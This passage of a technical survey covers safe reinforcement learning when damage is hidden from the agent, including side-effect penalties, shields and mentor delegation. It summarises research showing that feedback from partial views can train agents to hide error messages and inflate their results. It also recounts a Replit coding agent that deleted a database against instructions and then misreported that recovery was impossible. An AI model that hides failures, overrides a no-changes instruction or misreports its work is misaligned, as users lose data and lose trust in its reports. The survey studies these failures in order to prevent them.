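| Stochasticity | Deterministic or probabilistic | Certain whenever the pipe is blocked |
| Observability | Full, partial or unobserved | Unobserved |
| Exclusivity | Prevents the task or does not | Does not prevent it |

Observability changes how some of the other properties appear. Someone who watched the storeroom but not the pipe would think that floods happened at random, although a blocked pipe always causes one. Exclusivity matters too, because damage that stops the agent from finishing its task reduces its reward, whereas the flood does not.

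The survey also distinguishes between observing the damage and observing the conditions that trigger it. The pump controller can never see the flood, but it can inspect the pipe for evidence about the blockage. That evidence is enough to avoid most floods if somebody else reports the damage. Of the ten methods the survey compares, five work only for side effects that the agent can observe.

### A thousand runs of the pump

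Suppose the controller explores by running the pump 1,000 times without inspecting the pipe. Each time, it records the same gauge reading, the action "run" and a reward of 10, for a total of 10,000. The pipe was blocked during about 200 of those runs, so the owner lost about 20,000, and the true total is about −10,000.

More training on this record cannot correct the mistake, because the entries for the 200 harmful runs are the same as those for the other 800. More runs wouldn't help either. The hypothesis that the pipe never gets blocked and the hypothesis that it is blocked 20% of the time predict the same record, so by Bayes' rule the controller's probabilities for them don't change. If it began by giving each a probability of 50%, it would still do so after a million runs. With a water sensor in the storeroom, twenty runs without a flood would reduce the probability of the second hypothesis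 to about 1%, and a single flood would rule out the first.

Inspections would make the entries differ, but the differences wouldn't be useful because running the pump earns the controller a reward of 10 after either reading. The owner could learn far more by visiting the storeroom once, since after twenty uninspected runs there is a 99% chance that at least one has flooded it.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small test environments in which recorded and true results can differ. Each has a reward function, which the agent receives, and a performance function, which it never sees and which reflects what the designers want. In one environment, the agent gets 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step, and a box blocks the way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, from which nobody can retrieve it. This lowers the performance score by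 10 but doesn't change the reward. Two standard learning algorithms learned to collect the reward in these environments but did badly on the performance function wherever the two differed. The agent could see the box in the corner, but its reward didn't count the damage, as with the scratched wall. The pump controller's reward also leaves out the damage, and the controller can't see the storeroom.

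*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) gives a formal example that distinguishes what an agent does from what it knows it has done. The agent moves along a row of five positions. At each step, its sensor fails with a fixed probability and otherwise shows its position. The goal is to reach either end and then go directly to the centre. Moving left from the left end or right from the right end leads to the centre, though any move may fail.

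An agent can achieve a goal "without realizing it", as Cifuentes notes, because its policy depends on observations while the goal concerns true states. For example, an agent might move left whenever it can see where it is and right whenever its sensor fails. At the right end, it can achieve the goal only if the sensor fails, because otherwise it turns back. If the sensor fails 10% of the time and moves succeed 90% of the time, it has a 9% chance of achieving the goal from there. When it succeeds, it doesn't know that it had reached the end. If the sensor fails again, it also doesn't know that it has arrived at the centre.

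An agent can cause a flood without noticing, just as it can reach a goal without noticing. Cifuentes suggests that one could remove this oddity by defining goals in terms of observations. Defining damage that way would be a poor remedy, because a flood that no sensor detected would not count as a flood.

### Penalties for change

Nobody can list every kind of damage in advance, so some researchers have tried to penalise unnecessary change in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

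r − β · d(s; s′)

Here r is the ordinary reward, s is the state after the agent's action, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far s is from s′, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The designer has to choose both the baseline and the measure, and a poor choice of either can make the agent behave worse.

The simplest baseline for measuring side effects is the starting state, but using it penalizes the agent for changes it did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. With some of the side-effect measures, the agent took the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it.

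A do-nothing baseline, the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted, avoids this but creates another problem. Suppose a vase is about to fall off the end of a conveyor belt, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. The agent may rescue the vase, collect the reward, and then put the vase back on the belt to match the baseline, in which the vase breaks. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend a stepwise baseline, the state the world would be in if the agent had skipped only its latest action. To catch delayed damage, they project both the actual state and the baseline forward with no further actions and compare the results. Without this projection, an agent that put a vase on the belt would escape the penalty, because the vase would still be intact at the time of the comparison.

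For the measure d, they propose relative reachability. Let reach(s; x) be how easily the agent can get from state s to state x, from 0 for impossible to 1. Then

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(reach(s′; x) − reach(s; x), 0)

The sum covers every state x, and |S| is the number of states. The penalty is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline state, gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

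If we leave out the pipe, the pump example has only two states, "dry" and "wet". We assume the controller can flood the room but cannot dry it, so it can reach both states from "dry" but only "wet" from "wet". If the pump has just flooded a room that would have stayed dry had the controller waited, the penalty is β · [½ · (1 − 0) + ½ · (1 − 1)] = β/2. Setting β to 200 makes the penalty equal to the owner's loss of 100.

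But this calculation uses the true state. The controller has only the gauge reading, which is the same whether the controller runs the pump or waits. If the controller computes the penalty from its observations, s and s′ are identical, so the penalty is zero for each of the 200 floods, whatever the value of β.

The controller could do better by computing an expected penalty from a belief about the storeroom. With a model that included the storeroom and the 20% risk of a blockage, it would calculate an expected penalty of 0.2 × 100 = 20 for each uninspected run and would stop running the pump. It could do this without a storeroom sensor, but it would need the right model, which it cannot learn from its own record. In experiments, Krakovna and colleagues gave the agent a perfect model to predict what would happen if it did nothing. *Low impact agency* (2023) points out that an agent in a partially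 observed world must infer both the baseline and its own impact from an imperfect model, and leaves open the question of how impact measures behave as that model changes.

The do-nothing baseline can fail even when the agent's model is right. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent is driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash. The agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Researchers still use the stepwise version of this baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), for instance, combines it with a penalty for reductions in estimated future value.

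### Does attainable utility need a full view?

Attainable utility preservation penalises changes in what the agent could achieve if it had other goals. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, define the agent's reward as

R(s, a) − (λ/n) · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

There are n auxiliary goals. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most future reward the agent could earn on goal i after taking action a in state s, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is large for breaking a machine, because that reduces the agent's ability to pursue most goals that involve it, and small for moving a crate that the agent can easily move back.

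Arguably, the attainable utility method doesn't need a full view of the state, because the agent compares estimates of future reward rather than the states themselves, and it can learn these estimates from whatever it observes. Saisubramanian and colleagues' comparison table supports this argument, since it lists attainable utility among the methods that do not depend on whether the side effect is observable. But they warn in the text that the method assumes the agent's representation of the state is good enough to calculate the deviation.

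Turner and colleagues compared the method with plain PPO on four tasks in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns reward for building or removing certain patterns. The game's designers measure side effects by how much the agent disturbs fragile green patterns, which have no effect on its reward. Turner and colleagues used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network generated from randomly collected views of the game.

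| Task | Side effects, compared with PPO | Reward, compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, static board | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, static board with more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns, with cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove patterns, static board | About 75% | About the same |

The agent sees a window of 25 by 25 squares centred on itself, which can hide very little of the board. The benchmark boards published in *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) measure 26 by 26, so the window would show 92% of the squares. The agent also has a clear view of the green cells next to it when it disturbs them, but it doesn't have the score that counts them as damage. Turner and colleagues wrote that their method "has not yet been evaluated in partially observable domains". The SafeLife results therefore show that the method can reduce damage the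 agent sees but doesn't recognise as damage, but they do little to test it on hidden damage.

The reply is partly right, because a flood that eventually shorted the pump's motor would leave the controller unable to pursue any goal that required the pump. The controller could learn to expect this loss without ever seeing the storeroom. But if a flood changes nothing that the controller later observes, every auxiliary goal defined on its observations has the same value with or without the flood, so the penalty is zero however many such goals the designers add.

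*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) identifies a related limit, that attainable utility protects the agent's own options. The storeroom is useful to the owner but not to the controller. A penalty on the controller's lost options might therefore miss the flood even if a sensor detected it, unless one of the auxiliary goals involved a dry floor.

The penalty also starts late. Turner and colleagues' agent took random actions for its first 100,000 steps to collect images, then spent a million steps learning the auxiliary goal. The first 1.1 million steps of a standard five-million-step run therefore had no penalty, and the penalty then started at a hundredth of its final strength. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their agent can still make damaging mistakes during training.

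### When people report the damage

If the owner checks the storeroom after each run and tells the controller what happened, the controller can learn to avoid floods it never sees. Saisubramanian and colleagues developed a method that works this way. It uses people's feedback to penalize the agent in proportion to the severity of the damage, and the agent learns which situations and actions lead to damage.

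Under partial observability, the same observation can receive contradictory feedback. Without inspections, the owner would report a loss of 100 after 20% of runs and no loss after the rest, all at the same gauge reading. A controller that averages the reports estimates a loss of 20 and stops running the pump. One that follows the majority treats running as harmless. One that follows the worst report would not run the pump even after several "clear" inspections.

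With inspections, the controller could average the owner's reports separately for each reading and learn to run the pump only after "clear", which cuts floods from 20% of occasions to 3%. It would have to cause some floods first, though, because the owner can report only floods that have already happened.

How much the controller acts on the lesson also depends on its priorities. Saisubramanian and colleagues' method puts the task first and reduces side effects only within a "slack", the amount of task reward the agent may give up. The controller earns 10 per occasion by always running the pump, but 6.1 by inspecting once and running it only after "clear". With a slack of 2, it could use the inspection plan on about half of all occasions, which would reduce floods only to about 11%. Because the slack limits how much damage the method can prevent, they consider it unsuitable for safety-critical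 damage. Where the agent's model of the world leaves out the relevant features altogether, they suggest that people change the surroundings instead, as the owner might by installing a drain.

All of this assumes that the person giving feedback can see the damage. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method for training language models, people choose which of two runs they prefer, and the model is trained to produce runs they would rate highly. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when those people see only part of each run. In this analysis, the agent sees everything, while the person forms a belief about what happened from incomplete observations. If G is the true total reward of a run and G_obs is the total the person expects given what they saw, training favours runs with a high G_obs. The paper defines the overestimation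 error as max(0, G_obs − G) and the underestimation error as max(0, G − G_obs).

Suppose the pump's owner never visits the storeroom, judges runs from the controller's record, and believes that one run in 100 causes a flood. The owner then values every run at 10 − 1 = 9. A run that floods the room is worth −90, so the owner overestimates it by 99. A dry run is worth 10, so the owner underestimates it by 1. The average run is worth −10, but because the owner values it at 9, the owner trains the controller to keep running the pump.

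The agent can also learn to hide information from the person rating it. In Lang and colleagues' example, a software assistant tries to install a program and can hide error messages. Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 and leaving the computer untouched is worth 0. A user who sees an error rates the run at −5. A user who sees no message might think there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and rate it at −1. Hiding the message therefore improves the rating by 4 without repairing anything. An agent that tries this once while exploring gets a better score, whether or not it intends to deceive.

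Lang and colleagues proved that when the person's observations follow a fixed rule, a policy that looks best to the person but isn't must make its results look better than they are, sacrifice some performance to make a good impression, or both. For example, it might try to impress the person by filling the output with unnecessary detail. They cite 2024 experiments by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues as evidence that training on partial observations or hurried judgements can produce such behaviour in language models.

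Knowledge can again make up for missing observations. An owner who knew that one run in five causes a flood would correctly value running at −10 without opening the storeroom door. Lang and colleagues think it unrealistic to assume that a person knows both the agent and its environment perfectly, but in their small experiments, modelling what the person could see improved the results.

### Duplicate payments and deleted files

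For agents that operate software, a program often replaces the human judge, checking the final state and issuing the reward. It can miss damage for the same reasons. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) added mistakes to correct solutions for tasks in two widely used test environments. Some of the edited solutions left out part of the work or entered a wrong value. Others completed the task but also changed something nobody had asked for.

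In AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, one task is to request payment from each coworker who still owes money for a dinner. The correct solution sends three requests. When Abrich repeated the last one, a coworker received two, and the checking program still passed the run. Across 48 tasks, it passed six runs with confirmed duplicates. In WorkArena, where agents fill in business forms, its checker passed all 36 runs edited to include an extra field when it checked only once, after submission. A script on the page was supposed to flag such changes, but submitting the form loaded a new page, which erased the flag. Neither checker made a confirmed error on runs edited to leave the task itself incomplete or wrong.

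Three published training methods use AppWorld's checks as their reward, so they would give full reward to the run with the duplicate payment request. As with the flood, training would neither correct the behaviour nor encourage it. Abrich wrote the edits after reading the checkers' code, so the counts don't measure how often agents do such things. But hidden state can naturally lead to this behaviour, since an agent that can't tell whether its first request went through may send it again. In AppWorld's own baseline tests, agents made the same payment request twice in 29 failed runs. Adding a count of new records to the checks caught all six duplicates and still accepted the correct runs.

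Agents in ordinary use have made worse mistakes about what was on a computer. In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Google's coding agent Gemini CLI to move some files into a new folder. By his account, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can give the file the folder's name instead, so each file overwrote the one before. Listing the folder's contents after the first move would have revealed the problem.

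The same month, a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the software investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. The agent then told him that a rollback could not restore the data, but he tried one anyway and it worked.

Both agents were already in use, not exploring in training, so these cases are evidence about hidden state rather than trial and error. They show how little a software agent may know about the effects of a command it has just issued. Tools could provide some of that information. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites recent work arguing that a tool's interface should state its effects, so that an agent would know a command can overwrite a file before using it.

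## Blocking unsafe actions when the state is hidden

If a controller can learn about floods only by causing them, and may not notice them even then, it needs protection that does not depend on its own learning. A shield provides this by removing dangerous actions before the agent can choose one. An agent that sees the state can explore carefully to gather much of the information about danger that the shield needs, but if the state is hidden, people have to supply most of it in advance.

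### Careful exploration when the state is visible

In 2012, Moldovan and Abbeel kept their simulated Mars rover out of craters by letting it explore only places it could probably return from. They call an exploration policy δ-safe if the agent has a return policy that brings it home with probability at least δ whenever the agent is recalled, averaged over all the maps it considers possible.

In one small test grid, every square has a height from 1 to 5, and the agent can drop any distance but climb only one level at a time. The most promising unexplored area is to the east. The way back depends on a square the agent has not seen, and one of its five possible heights would block the route, so the chance of getting back is 80%. The agent stays away if δ = 1 but goes if δ is low enough.

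Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to check. The agent plans using an average of the possible maps and subtracts a penalty for each step with an uncertain result. If the agent's initial probabilities are right, this method never underestimates the risk, though in the grid example it doubles the estimated chance of failure.

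The Mars rover learned more when it could take more risk. It reduced the uncertainty of its map by 7,680 with δ at 98%, by 12,660 at 90% and by 35,975 at 70%. At 100%, it could not explore at all. These percentages apply to each plan, and the rover makes many. If it took the full 2% risk allowed at 98% on each of 50 independent plans, it would have a 64% chance of getting stranded.

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, proposed an algorithm called SafeMDP, which starts from a small set of safe states and gradually enlarges it. Each state has a numerical safety feature that must stay at or above a threshold h. The agent can measure this feature, with some error, in the states it visits. The algorithm assumes that the feature changes by at most L per unit of distance. If l(s) is the lowest plausible value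 in a safe state s, then another state s′ at distance d(s, s′) meets the threshold whenever

l(s) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h

For example, a robot might need a floor that can bear 100 kg. If the floor beneath it can bear at least 130 kg, and the strength changes by at most 10 kg per metre, the floor is strong enough everywhere within three metres.

The agent adds a state to its set only if it can also get there and back through safe states. It then visits whichever state it is least sure about among those that might help enlarge the set, and measures again. Turchetta and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the agent never enters an unsafe state and eventually explores everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. On a simulated patch of Mars, it explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach in 525 rounds, although this test used narrower safety margins than the proof requires.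 A version that didn't check whether it could return safely soon got stuck.

SafeMDP predicts the safety feature with a Gaussian process, a statistical method whose computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements. Its algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, keeps running totals for every state, so adding a measurement takes about the same time however many it already has.

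On Martian terrain data, CoLSAFE-MDP's exploration phase took 0.79 seconds, compared with 10.73 seconds for SNO-MDP, an earlier method based on Gaussian processes. CoLSAFE-MDP also certified as safe nearly three times as many states as SNO-MDP did. It had no safety violations and SNO-MDP had one, which is too small a difference to show that either is safer. CoLSAFE-MDP computes faster but needs more exploration steps.

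The two algorithms share most of their assumptions. Both require the agent to know where each move leads, start somewhere safe, and be able to measure the danger, which must change gradually from place to place. Moldovan and Abbeel's method can handle uncertain moves, but it needs sound initial probabilities, which their rover got from satellite height maps. In all three methods, the agent also knows exactly where it is. The pump controller cannot measure the water in the storeroom, and it cannot predict from finding the pipe clear once whether it will be clear the next time.

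### How a belief-support shield works

Carr and colleagues combined deep reinforcement learning with a shield for agents that do not see the whole state. The shield works as follows:

1. Before training, an engineer lists the possible states, the observations that each state can produce, and every transition that each action can cause. The engineer also marks the states to avoid and the goal states the agent should eventually reach.
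2. A program computes which belief supports are "winning". A support is winning if some policy starting from it has no chance of entering a state to avoid and reaches a goal state with probability 1.
3. During training, another program updates the agent's belief support after every action and observation.
4. Before each choice, the shield checks every observation that could follow each action. If any of them would leave the agent with a support that is not winning, the shield removes that action. The agent chooses freely among the rest.

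The update in step 3 is a version of the belief formula without the probabilities. If the old support is B, the agent takes action a and observes o, the new support is

B′ = {s′ : T(s′ | s, a) > 0 for some s in B, and O(o | s′) > 0}

It contains every state that the action could have led to and that could have produced the observation.

For example, a robot might move along a corridor of five squares, with a wall beside square 1 and an open lift shaft at square 5. Each move takes it one or two squares, unless the wall stops it sooner. It can see only whether it is next to the wall. It starts on square 1, so its support is {1}. After it moves east, the support is {2, 3}. Another move east could take it from square 3 into the shaft, so the shield removes that action, even though the move would be harmless from square 2. The robot can still go west. If it then sees no wall, it must be on square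 2, and the shield allows it to go east again.

A shield may have to forbid a support even when none of its states is harmful yet. The gas turbine is still intact after its eighth fuel increase, but by then the damage can't be prevented. The shield would therefore have to block the eighth increase, even though the reward is still rising at that point.

The hardest part is step 2, because n states can form up to 2ⁿ − 1 supports, or about 137 billion for 37 states. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) presents the method that Carr and colleagues use. It starts from supports in which the agent has certainly reached a goal and works backwards, so it doesn't have to list every support. At each stage, it searches for simple policies that stay out of the states to avoid and lead into winning supports it has already found. The method never counts a losing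 support as winning, but it may miss some winning ones, in which case the shield blocks some safe actions.

### Why the shield does not need probabilities

The shield must reduce the probability of entering a state the agent should avoid to zero. A transition to such a state violates this condition whether its probability is one in a million or 90%, so it matters only whether the transition is possible. The exact probabilities don't matter for reaching the goal either. If the agent can keep making attempts that each have at least some fixed positive chance of success, it will eventually succeed with probability 1, whether that chance is 90% or 1%. Two beliefs with the same support are therefore either both winning or both losing, so Junges and colleagues need only the support.

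This is useful because engineers often know what a machine can do but not how often it does it. For the pump, they would need to know that the pipe can get blocked, that running the pump would then flood the storeroom, and that an inspection can be wrong. They would not need the 20% or 85% figures, or the cost of a flood. They also would not need a sensor in the storeroom, because the shield removes the action that could cause the flood.

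Carr and colleagues proved that a shield that only has to avoid certain states needs a list of every transition that can happen, though the list may also include some that never do. If the shield also has to keep the goal within reach, the list has to be exact, because a transition that does not exist might look like a route to the goal.

### Six tasks with and without a shield

In 2022, Carr and colleagues tested the shield on six simulated grid tasks. In one, an agent crossed a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it had started or how far each move took it. In another, a rover had to reach the opposite corner without running out of fuel, using noisy readings of its position and battery. The other tasks involved avoiding, escaping or intercepting moving robots, and collecting rocks that might be dangerous. Computing each shield took between 2 and 167 seconds.

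The main learning algorithm was REINFORCE, which makes the actions from successful episodes more likely. It trained for 5,000 episodes on each task, with at most one safety violation per episode. The violation counts are averages over the six tasks.

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
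| Shield switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

Without a shield, the agent had a violation in about 63% of its training episodes. In the switch-off tests, the shield was fully active for the first 1,000 episodes. When it was switched off suddenly, the agent had learned some good behaviour but had never tried the actions the shield removed, so it had to learn to avoid them by trying them. In the gradual version, the probability that the shield was active fell from 1 to 0, so the agent met a few of the dangers while the shield still blocked most of them. Even 27 violations would be too many if a single one could destroy the machine.

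The shield also helped the agents learn their tasks. In the maze, an agent that chose at random crashed after about 12 steps. With the shield, it could not crash, and it reached the goal after about 47 steps on average, so it had successes to learn from. However, the shield only keeps the goal reachable and does not steer the agent towards it, so when the task was to escape a faster robot, a random agent with the shield still reached the exit only 8% of the time, compared with 1% without it.

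When Carr and colleagues made the same six tasks fully visible, REINFORCE quickly learned the best policy on all of them, even without a shield. Hidden state therefore caused much of the difficulty. In the task of avoiding patrolling robots, for example, an unshielded agent with a limited view learned to stay in a corner, where it earned a reward of −100 when 991 was possible. The comparison measured reward, so it does not show how many accidents the agent had while learning with a full view.

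Carr and colleagues tested whether the belief support could replace a shield by giving it to unshielded agents as an extra observation. The agents learned faster but still made unsafe choices, because the support summarises where the agent might be, not what an action could do there. In one maze run, one such agent estimated that going south was worth 784 and going west 733. South was a good move from some of its possible positions and risky from others. The agent went south twice and hit a trap. Even when an agent also received the list of actions the shield would have allowed, but was free to ignore it, it did worse than a shielded agent with only the ordinary observations.

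The shield can reduce performance when time is short. In the fuel task, the rover's movements were uncertain, so it needed some luck to reach the goal quickly. An unshielded rover that continued without recharging often arrived within 13 steps, while the shield kept sending the other rover back to recharge. The unshielded rover sometimes ran out of fuel, but it still received more reward in very short episodes. This advantage disappeared in longer ones.

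### Shields for larger environments

*Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* reduces computing time by dividing the environment into parts, such as the four quarters of a maze, and computing a separate shield for each. Each part includes the squares just beyond its border so that its shield can check moves that leave it. The agent may take an action only if every shield allows it.

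The paper compares how long it takes to compute a single shield and a compositional one, with each computation limited to 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

| Task | States | Single shield | Compositional shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, 6 × 6 | 37 | 1 s | 2 s |
| Maze, 16 × 16 | 257 | 6,314 s | 1,504 s |
| Maze, 20 × 20 | 401 | Not finished | 1,605 s |
| Escape, 8 × 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 213 s |
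| Intercept, 16 × 16 | 49,235 | Not finished | 4,601 s |

Whether a single shield is feasible can depend more on how many states look alike than on how many there are. The single shield was feasible for an escape task with 10,368 states but not for a maze with 401. In the maze, the agent sees only whether it is on a trap, at the exit or on some other square, so nearly all squares look the same and the number of possible supports is enormous.

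In the paper's published timings, the largest state count listed for an environment with a finished shield grew about fivefold, from 10,368 to 49,235, though the paper describes the improvement as two orders of magnitude. The compositional method also finished a shield for a 16 × 16 escape task, but the paper doesn't give that task's total number of states. Agents with compositional shields had no violations. They succeeded in 75% of runs during learning, compared with 90% for agents with a single shield and 25% for agents with none. Both kinds of shielded agent reached 95% after learning. The researchers divided each environment by hand and suggest automating this step.

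### Learning a shield from accidents

If nobody can list the dangers in advance, the agent could build a shield from its own mistakes. In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) store every catastrophic combination of state and action in a table and forbid the agent to repeat it. The shield therefore can't block a catastrophic action until the agent has already taken it once in that state.

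The agent also has to learn that the damage occurred and which action caused it. If a machine reaches a state where it is certain to break, but breaks ten steps later, forbidding the last action would not help. The table should contain the action that first made the damage unavoidable. Shperberg and colleagues assume that the agent receives a correct label for each action, perhaps from a simulator or an accident investigation. They also assume that the environment has distinct states that can recur and that the table fits in memory.

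The method was tested in a grid where some squares occasionally contained invisible lava. PPO with the table learned the best policy and never repeated a mistake, while every other algorithm repeated at least one within the first 200 episodes. Two cautious agents made fewer mistakes in total, but only because they almost never moved. When ten agents shared a table, they learned about ten times faster than agents with separate tables and made fewer mistakes as a group. A fleet of machines could benefit in the same way, because one machine's accident would keep all of them from repeating the mistake.

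The lava was invisible, but the agent received a signal that identified most common arrangements of lava, so it usually knew which table entries applied. The pump controller has no such signal. If it stored "normal gauge reading, run", it would never run the pump again after its first flood. If it stored "blocked pipe, run", the entry would be correct, but the controller would not know when to apply it. No sensor detects the flood, so the table would stay empty unless the owner reported one.

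### Where the guarantee fails

A belief-support shield can block unsafe actions before any accident has happened, but its guarantee no longer holds if the model is missing even one transition. Suppose the engineer believes that a filter keeps the pipe clear and leaves blockages out of the model. The belief support then never includes a blocked pipe, so the shield always allows the pump to run, and the pump floods the storeroom one time in five.

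Sometimes the agent's observations will expose such an error. If the agent observes something that should be impossible in every state it could have reached, its support becomes empty. Engineers could program the machine to stop when that happens. But the pump's gauge reads the same either way, and even an inspection result of "blocked" would not reveal the mistake, because the model allows for inspection errors.

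If the model listed every conceivable transition, the shield would have no safe action to offer. Moldovan and Abbeel point out that there is nearly always some very small chance of an unlucky sequence that breaks the system, and if the model included all such sequences, no support would be winning. Somebody therefore has to decide which possibilities are too unlikely to include. In Carr and colleagues' experiments, the model contained the simulator's actual transitions. The zero violations confirm that the shield works as the theorem predicts, but they do not show that engineers can write a complete list of transitions for a real machine.

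Recent work tries to learn the missing information from data. In some of the tests in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the program has to learn which transitions exist, given a minimum probability for any real one. If that minimum is 1%, 299 trials of an action would reveal any particular transition with about 95% confidence, but a trial that reveals a dangerous transition may also cause the damage. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) estimate transition probabilities while the agent explores and compute the shield from those estimates. They name balancing exploration and safety as one challenge. Both methods are for agents that see the state. An agent that cannot tell two states apart cannot simply count the transitions between them.

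The shield also does nothing to prevent harm that nobody marked as a state to avoid. If the engineer lists a burnt-out motor but not a flooded storeroom, the shield will protect the motor but still allow floods. Adding a penalty for flooding to the agent's reward later would not make the shield block them, because it ignores rewards.

Even with a complete list, the shield may leave the agent with little to do. A "clear" inspection of the pipe is sometimes wrong, so no number of "clear" inspections can remove "blocked" from the belief support. The shield would therefore prevent every flood, but only by never letting the pump run. The best plan based on probabilities earned 4.5 per occasion, counting the owner's losses, and caused a flood 0.6% of the time.

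Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, found the same weakness in systems that recognise their surroundings with a neural network, such as an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. They describe the belief-support shield as sound but possibly too conservative to be usable. Their alternative restores some of the probabilities. It assumes that engineers know exactly how the system moves between states, and uses labelled examples to estimate how often the network misreads each state. Because those estimates are uncertain, the shield uses a range for each error rate and tracks every belief consistent with those ranges. It allows an action only if the action has at least a chosen probability of being safe under all of these beliefs.

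Suppose the data showed that the pipe inspection is wrong between 10% and 20% of the time. After one "clear" reading, the chance of a blockage would be between 2.7% and 5.9%. A shield that required a 90% chance of safety would allow the pump to run, while one that required 99% would not. The 90% shield makes the pump useful again, but it no longer rules out floods. At the true risk of 4.2% per run, the chance of at least one flood in 100 runs would be about 99%.

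Scarbro and Mangal tested their approach on four simulated tasks and found it most useful when the belief-support shield was too restrictive and a shield based on single estimates of the error rates was too optimistic. The version with a proven guarantee was too slow for their largest models. A faster version checks only a sample of the possible beliefs, so it could miss a belief under which an action is dangerous.

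## Asking for help or holding back

A shield can block only the dangers that somebody listed beforehand. Often no such list exists, but a person would know what to do in the agent's place. Some researchers have therefore designed agents that, when unsure, let a mentor choose the action. The mentor can be a person or a trusted program. If there is nobody to ask, an agent may still be able to do nothing. In both cases, the agent has to recognise when it should not act alone, and hidden state can prevent this.

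### Leaving exploration to a mentor

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that an agent guaranteed to find the best behaviour never stops taking risks, then describe Mentee, an agent with a more modest aim. Mentee never experiments by itself. It takes the action it expects to earn the most reward on most steps, and watches a mentor act on the rest.

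Mentee assigns probabilities to every computable environment and to a range of policies that the mentor might be following, and updates both by Bayes' rule. For each length m, it calculates Vₘ, the information it expects to gain from m steps under the mentor. Leaving out an averaging over recent steps, it asks for help with probability

Σₘ 1/(m(m + 1)) · min(1, η · Vₘ/m)

η sets how readily Mentee asks for help. The weights 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on add up to 1. With η = 0.1, an agent that expected to gain one bit of information per step would ask 10% of the time, and one that expected to gain a hundredth of a bit would ask 0.1% of the time.

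Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that the probability of Mentee asking for help tends to 0, and that in the limit Mentee does at least as well as its mentor. The proof assumes that the mentor's true policy is among those Mentee considers, and that Mentee starts with only a finite amount to learn. If Mentee kept asking with more than some fixed probability, it would gain unlimited information, which contradicts the second assumption. Once the mentor has almost nothing left to teach, Mentee can accurately predict how much reward the mentor's policy would earn. If its own plan would earn less, Mentee would change the plan.

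The mentor does not have to be an expert. In the 2020 test on the 10 by 10 grid, the mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee asked for help on 6.7% of steps. It earned more reward than its mentor and the three exploring agents (Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq).

Cohen, Catt and Hutter acknowledge that Mentee is safe only when it explores. When it acts for reward, it relies on its own predictions, and a wrong prediction could still lead to its destruction.

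Mentee can also do damage when its predictions are right. Suppose its mentor is the pump's owner, who follows the best plan and inspects the pipe until one kind of reading outnumbers the other by two. Counting only the controller's own reward, this plan earns about 5.1 per occasion, while running the pump without inspecting earns 10. Mentee could therefore outperform its mentor, and satisfy its guarantee, by running the pump without inspecting, which floods the storeroom on one occasion in five.

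### Taking only actions the mentor might take

Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning also restricts what the agent may do alone. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the mentor's behaviour in it. It chooses its policy by posterior sampling, drawing a new hypothesis from time to time. It takes an action itself only if every hypothesis it still considers gives the mentor some chance of taking that action in the current state. Otherwise it delegates the step to the mentor and observes the mentor's action and the result. Cohen, Catt and Hutter summarise the rule as taking an action in a state only after seeing the mentor take it there.

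Delegating to a mentor solves Kosoy's two-state example, in which one of the two actions leads into a trap. If the mentor never enters traps, the agent learns a safe action from a single delegation.

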